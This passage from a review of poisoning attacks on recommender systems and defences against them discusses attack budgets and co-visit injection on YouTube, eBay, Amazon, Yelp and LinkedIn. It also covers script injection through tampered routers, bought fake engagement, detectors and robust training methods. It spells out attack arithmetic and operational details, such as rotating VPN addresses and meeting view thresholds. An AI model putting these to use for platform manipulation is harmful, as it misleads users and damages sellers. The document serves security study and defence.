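A platform may still detect fake profiles that pass the discriminator. The discriminator belongs to the attacker and evaluates one profile at a time, so it may miss patterns across hundreds of accounts that a platform could notice. CopyAttack needs no discriminator because real people wrote its profiles, but those profiles can still stand out on the platform where they are injected.

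### Budgets in accounts and in interactions

Critics of this literature object to the size of the attacks. A budget of 3% would mean 30,000 accounts on a service with a million users. The share of accounts can also hide how much data those accounts add:

| Attack and dataset | Accounts | Share of users | Interactions per account | False interactions relative to genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
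| LOKI, Amazon beauty | 671 fake | 3% | 15 | 6.9% |
| CopyAttack, MovieLens 10M | 30 fake | 0.16% | 695 | 4.8% |
| DRLAttack, MovieLens 100K | 28 fake | 3% | 30 | 0.8% |
| Wang and Ge, MovieLens 1M | 180 fake | 3% | 160 | 2.9% |
| Wang and Ge, Last.fm | 60 fake | 10% | 300 | 11% |
| CREAT, MovieLens 1M | 604 real | 10% | up to 2 | 0.1% |

CopyAttack uses by far the fewest accounts relative to the size of the service, not counting the 50 planted ones. But its average copied history is about 30 times as long as the average genuine one in that dataset. Although the histories are real, 30 new accounts with 700 films each would still be conspicuous. Its budget on MovieLens 20M is more convincing, with 255 films per account and less than 1% of the interactions.

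Some of these attacks also worked with smaller budgets than the main experiments used. In *DRLAttack*, nine fake accounts on MovieLens 100K achieved an HR@10 of 0.9%, compared with 1.1% for 28. On Last.fm, the attack by Wang and Ge did the most damage with 20 accounts, fewer than the 60 in the main experiment. The results that Mao and colleagues got with 0.05% fake accounts in *IndirectAD* also suggest that small budgets can work. For an obscure item, the fake accounts' share of all users matters less than the number of genuine records about that item, which may be three or four on a small service or a large one. A larger service does have more rival items and more genuine evidence for them.

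That reply is more convincing for budgets than for dataset size. When an attack beats a simple recipe by four people, as in *DRLAttack*, or the measured harm falls on 220 women, chance can produce much of the result.

### What the attacker is assumed to know

Most of these attackers have access that an outsider would not. LOKI's attacker can read every user's full activity history. In CREAT's experiments, the attacker has the victim model. Even the black-box attacker in *DRLAttack* uses the training records to design its planted accounts and find items that resemble the target.

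Wang and Ge defend the assumption by pointing out that anyone can read most of the ratings on an open platform. This is true of published reviews, but not of the plays, clicks and skips from which large recommenders mostly learn. They also found, in a test on one victim and one dataset, that an attacker with 30% of each user's interactions could carry out a fairly strong attack. In CREAT, Su and colleagues argue that an attacker can reconstruct a close copy of a recommender from its outputs, with little or no user data. They cite other work for this and do not test their attack on such a copy.

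CopyAttack requires much less. Its attacker needs data from a similar service and the recommendation lists shown to its own planted accounts. But the victim must respond to new accounts immediately, so the attack suits a news recommender better than one that retrains on its own schedule.

Another defence of these experiments accepts that their assumptions are generous to the attacker. Wang and Ge argue that platforms will underestimate how far their fairness can deteriorate if they test only weak attacks. On this view, the experiments estimate the worst that a well-informed attacker could do. That estimate is useful to a platform's security team, but the public can learn little from it about how often outsiders succeed.

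### Transfer to another victim

An attacker who trains on a substitute model depends on transfer, meaning that false data designed for one model also works on another. The evidence for transfer is mixed. Wang and Ge trained their attack to widen the F1 gap on a matrix factorisation model, and the resulting profiles widened it in all eight cases, including those with graph networks. CopyAttack+ gained 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points over CopyAttack by using a substitute trained on a different service's users. LOKI's success is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues describe a test that hides the victim from the attacker but build the substitute from "the aggregation of all the methods", which may include the victim's own method.

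The comparison attacks in the study by Wang and Ge show how transfer can fail. One of them, also designed on a matrix factorisation model, was meant to widen LightGCN's gap on MovieLens but narrowed it from 0.19 to 0.16. False data that fails to transfer can therefore help the platform, and an attacker who cannot observe the victim would not find out.

Several designs try to make attacks transfer more reliably from substitute recommenders to the victim. LOKI averages over several recommenders so that the false data does not depend on the peculiarities of one. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) looks for profiles that still work when the substitute changes in the way that hurts the attack most. Both prepare the attacker for victims that resemble the substitutes.

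None of these attackers has been tested against a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which may differ from the tested victims in more than model structure. LOKI, PoisonRec, DRLAttack and the fairness attack all assume that a fake account can interact with any item at any time, and their policies learn which items to choose. If a recommender trains only on responses to its own recommendations, as YouTube's did, the attacker's policy would have to learn which histories get the target item recommended, and it would have far fewer successes to learn from.

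## Tests and observations on live platforms

In the attacks described in the last section, researchers targeted recommenders they had trained themselves, mostly on public datasets. Two studies, from 2017 and 2019, sent fake visits to services with real users and changed what other people were recommended. More recent evidence from live platforms mostly concerns how much fake engagement exists and how much of it the platforms remove, rather than what a recommender learns from it.

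### False co-visits on five services

A co-visit occurs when someone opens two items in the same browser session. Sites can build lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" by counting co-visits, much like the counting rule in the film example. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked such lists on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

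In a method that YouTube had made public, the link between the video on screen, $j$, and another video, $t$, had the score

$$s_{jt} = \frac{w_{jt}}{w_j\,w_t}$$

where $w_{jt}$ is the number of co-visits and $w_j$ and $w_t$ are the two view counts. Since $w_j$ is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends on $w_{jt}/w_t$, the share of a video's views that were co-visits with the video on screen.

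Suppose the last video on the list has 1,000 views, 50 of them co-visits, so its share is 5%. A target video with 600 views and no co-visits needs 32 false co-visits to overtake it, because 32/632 is just over 5%. A target with 60,000 views would need about 3,160. Dividing by popularity favours little-watched videos, much as a small propensity favoured item B in the example of the twenty false clicks. YouTube therefore excluded videos below a minimum view count, but false visits can also be used to reach that minimum. If it were 500, the owner of a brand-new video could make 50 false co-visits with each of ten other videos, which would reach the minimum and give the new video a 10% share with each.

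Yang and colleagues ran the attack from a single server that opened pairs of pages at irregular intervals. A commercial VPN, which cost about ten dollars a month, let it switch between more than 100 internet addresses around the world. They spent about a week estimating data the services did not show, such as each item's popularity, and then attacked for three weeks. Every 12 hours the system checked the lists and could drop pairings that had failed.

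On each service, researchers picked 20 items at random to promote and 20 to demote. An outsider cannot delete genuine co-visits, so they demoted an item by promoting the items ranked just below it until it fell off the recommendation list. This took more false visits than promotion did.

| Service | Places counted | False co-visits per 12 hours | Result for promoted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | about 2,400 | on the lists of over 200 videos each, on average |
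| eBay | 5 | 2,400 | fewer lists than on YouTube, and a lower success rate |
| Amazon | 4 | 3,000 | reached some lists, counting only products whose list stayed in place |
| Yelp | 3 | 3,000 | on the lists of over 20 restaurants each, on average |
| LinkedIn | not stated | not stated | on about 15 more lists each, on average |

At a rate of 2,400 every 12 hours, the attack would have sent YouTube about 100,000 false co-visits over the three weeks. It succeeded on more than half of the chosen videos, all of which had between 500 and 10,000 views. Recommendation lists changed one to two days after the visits.

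On average, the videos whose recommendation lists included a given target had more than 600,000 views combined. The videos already had these views, so the figure does not measure how many people saw the target recommended. Yang and colleagues did not report how many people clicked on the target or how long it stayed on the lists after the visits stopped.

eBay gave much more weight to registered users, so the attack there used ten fake accounts. It also hid view counts, and the attack system wasted visits on pairings that were harder to create than they appeared. Amazon replaced the view-based list with a purchase-based one once a product had sold a few times, and false purchases cost money. On Yelp, some restaurants stayed on the lists whatever the attackers did, possibly because they had paid to be there.

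A second YouTube test covered personalized recommendations. The team registered 25 accounts to act as victims, had each watch up to 100 random videos, and made them like or subscribe to some. The attacker knew only the likes and subscriptions. As the number of false co-visits rose, the target video reached the top ten for more of these accounts, although the attacker had not altered their histories.

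The study has no comparison group of similar pairs that the attackers left alone. Some targets might have joined some lists anyway, because the attackers paired items from the same category or with similar keywords. Ordinary turnover in the lists is unlikely to explain 200 lists per video, but it could explain part of the smaller results on LinkedIn and Yelp.

Yang and colleagues accepted that they could not get these results without affecting real services. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, and used their own accounts as victims in the test of personal recommendations. Their discussion of risks covers the companies and the users who might receive an odd recommendation, but not the owners of the items the attacks demoted, who included sellers, restaurants and people on LinkedIn.

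### Visits from tampered web pages

False records can also enter a log through genuine accounts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, studied an attacker who controls a Wi-Fi hotspot, a router or a proxy server. When someone opens an unencrypted web page, the attacker adds a script that silently opens YouTube videos in a hidden window. If that person is logged in to YouTube, the false visits come from their own account, which has a genuine history, so a search for fake accounts would not find them. Encrypting the page with HTTPS blocks this attack.

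The team ran the tampered router only against their own accounts, without intercepting strangers' traffic, and used scripts to imitate visits from many victims. In the main test, a script repeatedly opened an "anchor" item and a target item in the same session, in most cases for a week. The test succeeded if the target was added to the anchor's list. Anonymous visits could succeed only by changing the list for everyone, whereas the logged-in test checked the list shown to the account that had made the visits.

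| Service | Pairs per test | Target joined the list for everyone | Target joined the list for the visiting account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market (Chinese app store) | 50 | 82% | 88% |
| Taobao | 50 | 30% | 44% |
| YouTube | 100 | 7% | 68% |
| Yelp | 50 | 0% | 4% |

Only the third column is relevant to poisoning. The last column mostly shows that a service adapts to what an account has just viewed, as personalisation is meant to do. This is still a nuisance for the owner of a hijacked account, and it resembles test-time perturbation because the recommender receives an altered history.

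The 7% success rate on YouTube was far lower than the rate two years earlier, when attacks succeeded on more than half of the chosen videos. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YouTube could detect some of the false visits. They also chose far more popular anchors, with 2.4 million views on average, and the seven on which the attack succeeded averaged only 75,700. The number of visits probably mattered too. Each session took about five minutes including the pause, so a script running one session at a time could complete about 2,000 in a week, or 20 for each pair. Yang and colleagues sent more than that every 12 hours. The two studies therefore do not establish that YouTube had become harder to manipulate.

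Like the earlier study, this one had no control group of similar pairs left alone. The lack of one matters more here because Zhang and colleagues chose each anchor for its similarity to the target, and similar items tend to end up on each other's lists. Several of the seven successful pairs out of 100 could have become linked anyway. The 41 successes out of 50 on the 360 App Market are much harder to explain that way, especially as most came within two days.

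In another YouTube test, nine accounts liked both videos in each pair and left a short comment on each. Afterward, 15 of 100 target videos appeared in the anchor's recommendation list for all users, including next to videos with millions of views. A week of anonymous viewing had placed 7, so explicit feedback from nine accounts may have been more effective, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The team did not run this test on Yelp because false restaurant reviews could have misled customers.

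The team also put chosen videos into the watch histories of nine accounts and checked their home pages. More of the target videos appeared for accounts whose earlier history the team had deleted than for accounts that kept theirs. On Taobao, the same approach failed for all 50 targets.

### Which recommender was under attack

Neither study shows that false records changed a recommender trained by reinforcement learning or against a discriminator. Yang and colleagues targeted co-visit counts and write that their attack's effect on YouTube's newer deep learning recommender is unclear. That recommender was also not the policy-gradient system that Chen and colleagues described in 2018. The second study may have overlapped with YouTube's use of the policy-gradient system, but YouTube's lists drew on several recommenders, and an outsider cannot tell which one supplied a given video.

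Both teams opened the items directly, so a policy that trains only on responses to its own recommendations would not have counted these visits as actions. The 2017 and 2019 results are good evidence that outsiders could alter live recommendations with few resources, but they provide little evidence about how a policy would respond.

### Fake engagement for sale

An attacker can buy engagement instead of writing software to produce it. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested this market between September and November 2025 for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. They published 126 posts on seven platforms from accounts they had set up for the test, and bought engagement for the posts from commercial providers. They received about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 different accounts.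 The report puts the cost at €252, although its summary gives the same sum for a separate test with advertisements.

A ready-made TikTok account cost about 7 euro cents, and an Instagram account less than one cent. On a service with a million users, a 3% poisoning budget requires 30,000 accounts, which would cost roughly €2,200 at the TikTok price. The purchase price therefore doesn't make such budgets unrealistic, but the work of giving each account a convincing history or the loss of accounts to removal might.

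The team checked the accounts after five weeks and the engagement after four:

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Bought engagement still in place |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two figures for TikTok's remaining engagement, one in a table and one in the text. On average, the platforms removed half of the accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 test.

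The two columns often differ. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but kept most of their engagement, and Bluesky kept all of it. If a platform also keeps such engagement in its training log, banning an account would not undo the account's effect on the recommender. The test cannot show whether platforms do this, because it tracked publicly visible engagement, and a platform may keep a fake like on a public counter but exclude it from training, or the reverse. It also did not measure whether the posts reached more people through recommendations.

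### The platforms' own counts

TikTok publishes fake account totals every quarter. It removed 77.0 million fake accounts worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025), and 118.6 million in the third, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026) gives 147.7 million for the fourth quarter. The figure fell to 86 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*, which describes these as accounts that TikTok "took action on".

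The number of fake accounts on TikTok may not have followed the same path as removals. Removals rise when more fake accounts arrive or when detection improves, and one large purge can make up most of a quarter's total. The counting method may also have changed. A separate joint venture took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026 and now publishes its own reports, so the worldwide total may no longer cover the same users.

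*TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that from April to June 2026 the company removed 14.6 million fake accounts and 781.4 million fake followers, and blocked the creation of another 64.8 million spam accounts. These numbers rose sharply from the previous quarter, which Hutchinson notes could be due to more spam or better detection. In *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025), the company's European policy director states that removals of fake followers fell in the first half of 2025 while removals of fake likes rose.

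Moldova Live's *TikTok in Moldova takes stock* reports that TikTok deleted over 134,000 fake accounts and stopped 2.9 million fake likes over three months before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. These figures are strong evidence that someone tried to inflate engagement there, but they don't show how many fake likes got through or whether any video reached more voters because of them.

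The number of fake accounts TikTok removed doesn't show how many it missed. If the 147.7 million removed accounts were 90% of all the fake ones, TikTok missed about 16 million, but if they were half, it missed another 147.7 million. The market test overlapped with the quarter in which TikTok reported that record total, yet TikTok removed only 4% of the fake accounts that had delivered the bought engagement. The two results are compatible, since TikTok may catch most fake accounts soon after they open, while the sellers use the ones that survive.

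### From a fake like to a recommendation

Most fake engagement probably has little to do with recommenders. People may buy followers to look popular to sponsors, or false plays of a song to raise its chart position or collect royalties. The seller has no reason to choose histories that resemble those of real listeners, the kind that the attacks in *PARL* and *AlignPoison* depend on. False plays can still influence the recommender, because a training log records what an account did but not why.

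TikTok regards its recommender as a target. TikTok (2024) states in its community guidelines that authentic engagement informs what the service recommends, and it bans the sale of services that try to deceive the recommendation system. When the company finds inflated numbers, it removes the fake followers or likes. It also excludes videos that try to trick people into adding likes or followers from the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations, but that rule concerns a video's content and not who has liked it. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) adds that the company looks for fake likes and follows by examining how accounts behave.

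The guidelines do not cover whether a removed like is also deleted from the recommender's training data, or whether TikTok retrains or corrects a model that has already learned from it. These steps matter most here, because the like may have affected a continuously trained model before anyone found it.

An outsider could measure the effect of bought engagement with a fairly simple experiment. Researchers would take a large set of similar new posts, buy likes for a random half, and count how often the service then recommends each post to genuine users. The random choice would provide the comparison group that both field studies lacked. The researchers would have to subtract the bought views, and they should use their own posts so that no other creator directly gains or loses.

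Even a clear difference would not prove that the recommender had learned from false data. A service may use a post's current number of likes as an input to an unchanged model, or rank popular posts higher by a fixed rule. In either case, the bought likes would raise the post's ranking without any training. A rise within minutes suggests a live counter, while a rise after a day or two suggests a model update, but the two would be hard to tell apart on a platform that trains continuously. Only the platform can settle the question, by training one copy of the model with the false records and one without, and comparing their recommendations.

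## Defences and how they were tested

A platform that deletes a fake account may still have the account's records in its training log. It can filter the log before training, train in a way that limits the effect of false records, or check the trained model's recommendations. Each measure can make the service worse for honest users, and a measure that stops current attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

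### Filtering the log before training

Most detectors look for traces of simple attacks, such as accounts with nearly identical histories, accounts that mostly interact with obscure items, or groups of accounts that act on the same items together. In their 2024 survey of poisoning, Wang and colleagues distinguish filters that learn from labelled fraud, those that cluster similar accounts, and those that work with confidence levels.

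*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared four older detectors with two language models that read the titles and descriptions of the items in an account's history. There was one fake account for every 100 real users, and each fake account had as many interactions as the average user.

Li and colleagues' own detector first flags any account whose history closely resembles another account's or contains a large share of obscure items. A small language model then reads the flagged histories and judges whether a real person would have chosen those items together. They trained this model with GRPO on labelled histories, with a larger penalty for missing a fake account than for judging a real one to be fake.

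The table shows part of their results. PoisonRec is the attack that builds its profiles by reinforcement learning.

| Detector | Random profiles caught, MovieLens | PoisonRec profiles caught, MovieLens | PoisonRec profiles caught, Amazon clothing | Honest MovieLens users flagged, average over six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect (similar histories) | 53% | 0% | 80% | 16.8% |
| CBS (suspicion spreads between accounts) | 93% | 95% | 27% | 1.6% |
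| GAGE (clusters in a graph) | 0% | 47% | 87% | 24.9% |
| DGA-MFCA (coordinated groups) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 90% | 92% | 95% | 0.7% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.07% |

Learned fake profiles were not always harder to detect than random ones. An older detector could catch every fake profile on one dataset and none on another. Against PoisonRec on MovieLens, PCA-VarSelect flagged about 1,000 of the 6,040 real users and none of the 60 fake ones.

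Even SemanticShield's low false alarm rate would flag many genuine users on a large service. With a million users and 500 fake accounts, a rate of 0.07% would flag about 700 genuine users, and the 0.5% rate on the clothing data would flag about 5,000. Most of the flagged histories would then be genuine, so deleting them all would remove more real data than fake. Giving suspicious accounts less weight in training makes each mistake less harmful. A language-model method called LoRec does this, according to the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues.

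Filtering hardly changed ordinary accuracy. On MovieLens, the hit ratio at 50 was 34.7% without an attack, 34.3% with one, and 34.5% after SemanticShield removed the accounts it flagged. This ratio measures how often users got items they wanted, so it doesn't show how often they still got the promoted ones.

Li and colleagues trained their detector on the six attack methods they later tested it on. It also caught at least 96.7% of the profiles from two methods it had not trained on, but neither method was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the first step could give every account a different history made mostly of popular items, and those histories would never reach the language model. A language model should also rate histories copied from real people, as in CopyAttack, as coherent.

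Recent attacks already hide some of these traces. Mao and colleagues describe a version of IndirectAD in which the trigger and the target appear together in only some of the fake profiles, because a pair that recurs in all of them is easy to spot. Their smallest attack on the Amazon books data used five accounts among about 22,000 users, which leaves a clustering method few fake profiles to group. The profiles in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* are scattered among real users, whereas those of an earlier attack form tight clusters. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, a coordinating program directs a group of AI agents that change roles during the attack, and the resulting profiles made representative detectors less effective.

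### Learning algorithms with guarantees

Some training methods come with a proof that limits the damage from any false records left after filtering. Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, study ranked lists in which each customer clicks the first attractive item, as in the work on fake users by Golrezaei and colleagues. If $c_{k,t}$ is the change an attacker makes to the response to item $k$ in round $t$, and $S(t)$ is the list shown, the corruption budget $C$ satisfies

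$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{k\in S(t)}|c_{k,t}| \le C$$

A fake customer who answers one list uses at most 1 of this budget, however long the list is. Ghaffari and colleagues state that their algorithm, M²UCB-V, has a regret of at most

$$O\!\left(KC+\frac{K\log T}{\Delta}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of items and $\Delta$ the smallest gap in click rate between an item that belongs on the list and one that does not. The second term is the normal cost of learning. The first is the cost of the attack, and it does not grow with the number of customers. In the earlier FORC algorithm, $C$ is multiplied by factors that grow as the items' click rates get closer, so each fake customer can do more harm when products are similar.

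The algorithm shuffles an item's responses, splits them into blocks, and takes each block's median, which is 1 if most of the responses are clicks and 0 otherwise. It averages the medians and converts the average back into a click rate. The argument is that false responses cannot decide a median if they are a minority in every block.

This argument has a gap when the responses are only clicks and non-clicks. Suppose real customers click an item 600 times in 1,000, and the attacker turns 100 of the clicks into non-clicks. The list then contains 500 clicks, like an honest list for an item with a 50% click rate. Once the algorithm has shuffled the two lists, they are indistinguishable, so it must estimate about 0.5 for both, and medians cannot recover the true rate of 0.6. The only remaining protection is that the algorithm begins by showing every item $10C$ times, which keeps false responses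 to a tenth of the total. An error of 0.1 can still put a good item below a worse one, so the bound is doubtful for click data.

The simulations do not depend on the bound. Ghaffari and colleagues converted ratings of 500 films, 500 musical artists and 529 restaurants from a Yelp search for pizza in Philadelphia into click rates, then simulated 40,000 customers. The attacker reversed every response in the first 5% to 25% of rounds. With 5% corruption, $C$ is 2,000 and the bound's $KC$ term is about a million, far more than the 40,000 clicks that could be lost.

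M²UCB-V lost fewer clicks than four other algorithms at every corruption level on Yelp and MovieLens, and at corruption levels up to 15% on Last.fm. With no corruption it was among the best, so its protection reduced performance little, whereas CascadeRAC, an older robust method, was the worst. The attacker followed one fixed plan that did not adapt to the algorithm.

#### A certificate against attackers who adapt

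Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate the most harm an attacker can do while watching the model learn. In their setting, the model updates its parameters $\theta$ after each record, and each record comes from the attacker with probability $\epsilon$. The attacker can see all past parameters and choose any record from an allowed set $\mathcal{A}$.

If $\ell(\theta)$ measures the harm and $\theta'$ denotes the parameters after the next update, then for any function $\lambda$ the long-run average harm is at most

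$$\sup_{\theta,\;z\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)+\ell(\theta)$$

In the long run, the average $\lambda$ is the same before and after an update, so those two terms cancel and only the harm remains. The hard part is finding a $\lambda$ that makes the bound small.

For an invented example, take a learner that tracks an average by moving 1% of the way towards each new record. Honest records have a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacker supplies 5% of the records, and a false record can lie at most 1 from the true average. With $\lambda(\theta)=100\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the error of the estimate, the formula can be worked out by hand:

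| Attacker | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0013 |
| Always submits the highest allowed value | 0.0039 |
| Any attacker, including one who watches every update | at most 0.0054 |

An attacker who watches the estimate can push it further in whichever direction chance has already moved it. The certificate covers this and every other strategy within the limits.

Bose and colleagues use such bounds to choose how much regularisation or random noise to add to training. Both reduce the attacker's influence but can reduce accuracy, and a setting $\kappa$ determines how much accuracy to give up. They tested the method on tasks with 1% to 5% false records, including image classification and a simple reward model that scores the helpfulness of text. In the image tests, attackers who could see the parameters did less damage than the certified maximum.

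The certificate holds even against an attacker who sees every update, but so far it covers only averages and linear models. The reward models in Kuaishou's and JD's recommenders are deep networks, which Bose and colleagues leave to future work. The certificate also needs a limit on how extreme a false record can be, which is easier to set for ratings and clicks than for the choice of items in a fake history.

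### Training against simulated attacks

In adversarial collaborative filtering, the platform deliberately disturbs its own model during training. "Adversarial" here does not involve a discriminator. If $\Theta$ contains the vectors that represent users and items, the model minimises

$$L(\Theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L(\Theta+\Delta)$$

The second term trains the model to recommend well even under the small shift $\Delta$ in the vectors that most harms its recommendations. Poisoning works by shifting these vectors, so a model that tolerates small shifts should be harder to poison.

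In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues presented PamaCF, a version that allows larger shifts for users with longer vectors. They compared it with APR, an earlier version with the same limit for every user, on a matrix factorisation recommender. The table gives the percentage of users whose top 50 contained the promoted item, which was zero without an attack.

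| Dataset | Attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (places visited) | Random items | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla | Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Yelp | Popular items | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| Yelp | Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| MIND (news) | Popular items | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.016 |

On average, PamaCF cut the attacks' success by nearly half compared with the best other defence in each case. But the attacks were weak to begin with, reaching at most a quarter of one percent of users. APR made the random attack on Gowalla more successful, so adversarial training does not always help.

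The defence improved accuracy on clean data in all three datasets. On Gowalla, the share of users' held-out places that appeared in their top 20 recommendations rose from 11.4% to 13.5%. In image recognition, by contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Zhang and colleagues' proof for recommenders covers a simplified system with one item and compares adversarial with ordinary training after the same number of rounds, which leaves open whether ordinary training would catch up with more rounds. GraphRfi, a detector they tested alongside PamaCF, lowered accuracy on clean Gowalla data to 10.4% because it mistook some genuine users for fakes.

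The attackers did not know the model or adapt to the defence. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* later tested its attack on MovieLens 1M against PamaCF, against a filter that removes suspected fakes, and against APT, which adds the platform's own fake users to the training data to make the model more robust. All three weakened the attack, but it still did better than older attacks against each.

#### What changes when the attacker adapts

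Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether training against one attacker protects against a cleverer one. Their learner, AT-DPT, is a transformer that chooses among five arms based on its past choices and rewards, without changing its parameters. They trained it against attackers that falsified 40% of the rewards. A fixed attacker always adds the same amount to an arm's reward, while an adaptive one also uses the learner's earlier choices. Both kinds of attacker in the table trained against AT-DPT itself. The figures are regret over 500 rounds, so lower is better.

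| Learner | No attack | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm | 9.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| Transformer without adversarial training | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| AT-DPT trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| AT-DPT trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training against fixed attackers gave almost no protection against an adaptive one. Training against adaptive attackers did give protection, but it more than doubled the regret of Thompson sampling on clean data. Recommenders that have only faced attackers unaware of the defence could also be vulnerable to adaptive ones.

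The method also requires training labels that give the best choice, but no platform knows the best video for each user. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the correct labels with the second-best choice, regret under a fixed attack rose from 24 to 41.

### Using the reward model only where it seems reliable

Generative recommenders can limit how much they learn from a doubtful reward, which resembles capping a propensity weight. JD's *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (June 2026) describes AdaGRPO, which does this separately for each training example to handle the reward model's errors on honest data.

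The JD team first checked how often the reward model was useful. For each user, the recommender generated 50 candidates, and the team noted where the product the user chose next would rank. Reordering the candidates by reward improved that rank by only half a place on average. The improvement was 11 places where the recommender had ranked the product poorly, and 23 places where the reward model could also separate it from irrelevant products. Only 11.6% of cases met both conditions.

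AdaGRPO therefore always trains on the logged next product and adds the reinforcement learning update only if an example passes two tests:

1. The recommender ranks the logged product outside the top third of its own candidates.
2. The reward model ranks that product in the top third, and ranks five items generated for other users in roughly the bottom tenth.

The table gives the results at the end of training. The live changes are relative to the system JD was running at the time.

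| Training | Next product in top ten | Invalid items generated | Live page views | Live click-through | Live time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.01% | 0.08% | – | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.39% | 0.89% | – | – | – |
| Both, in a fixed mixture | 11.06% | 0.59% | +0.09% | −0.09% | +0.01% |
| AdaGRPO | 11.63% | 0.27% | +0.43% | +0.27% | +0.23% |

The fixed mixture raised the reward model's average score for the top ten from 0.198 to 0.239, but none of its three changes in live tests was statistically significant, while all three of AdaGRPO's were. The live tests do not compare the methods directly, because they ran in different weeks of March against different versions of the existing system. AdaGRPO's overall offline lead of 0.57 percentage points over the fixed mixture is also uncertain. When the JD team split the test cases into five groups by difficulty,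 AdaGRPO was slightly behind in the easiest group and led by less than 0.2 points in each of the other four, which is too little to produce the overall lead.

As at Kuaishou, better scores from the reward model did not mean that users noticed a difference. Injected false clicks that inflate those scores would widen the gap between the scores and users' experience, and only a test on real users or trusted data would reveal it.

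The two tests offer less protection. Suppose false clicks have inflated the reward for film D. For a genuine user, D is one of 50 candidates and can push the film they chose down by only one place, so the example will usually still pass and D will receive a high reward. For a fake account, the logged next film is D. If D is obscure, the recommender ranks it low, which satisfies the first test, and the poisoned reward model ranks it high, which helps to satisfy the second. AdaGRPO assumes the log is correct, and the JD team lists this among the method's limitations. The tests reduce the number of examples through which a poisoned reward model can influence the policy, but nobody has tried AdaGRPO under attack.

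### Checking a trained policy's choices

After training, a platform can look for signs that someone is tampering with the policy's input. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested this defence on a reinforcement learning recommender that finds products by moving step by step through a graph of users, products and product features. They used Amazon data on beauty products, phones and clothing.

Their attacker knows the network and alters the numbers that represent the state. The basic method, FGSM, computes how the learner's loss $J$ changes with each number in the state $s$ and moves every number by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

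$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s J)$$

Some variants change only the most sensitive number, and others scale the change to the gradient. JSMA and Deepfool use the gradients of the policy's actions instead. A "counterfactual" attack swaps part of one state for part of another.

The detector is a recurrent network that reads the sequence of steps the policy took, without examining the altered input, and estimates whether someone had perturbed the state. Wang and colleagues trained it on a single attack method. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of perturbed cases the detector caught. The table shows the results for beauty products.

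| Perturbation | Hit ratio | Detector's precision | Detector's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | – | – |
| FGSM, most sensitive number | 6.6% | 92% | 89% |
| FGSM, every number equally | 7.4% | 92% | 87% |
| JSMA | 8.3% | 91% | 79% |
| Deepfool | 9.5% | 92% | 84% |
| FGSM, scaled to the gradient | 13.8% | 61% | 12% |
| Counterfactual | 14.1% | 90% | 90% |

The detector generalised to other attacks because most of them shifted the policy's choices in similar ways. It missed nearly all the perturbations scaled to the gradient, which left the choices close to normal and did little damage.

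In another test, the attacker altered the state only when the policy strongly preferred one action over the next best, rather than at every step. It did comparable damage with a third to a half as many perturbations. The detector caught 88% of cases when about 32% of steps were perturbed, but only 40% when 12% were.

The detector leaves the policy unchanged, so it harms honest users only through false alarms. If the test contained equal numbers of normal and perturbed cases, the figures in the table imply that about 8% of the normal ones set off an alarm. At that rate, if only one case in 100 were perturbed, about nine in ten alarms would be false. Wang and colleagues note that attackers can defeat many detectors by optimising against them, but they did not test their own detector this way.

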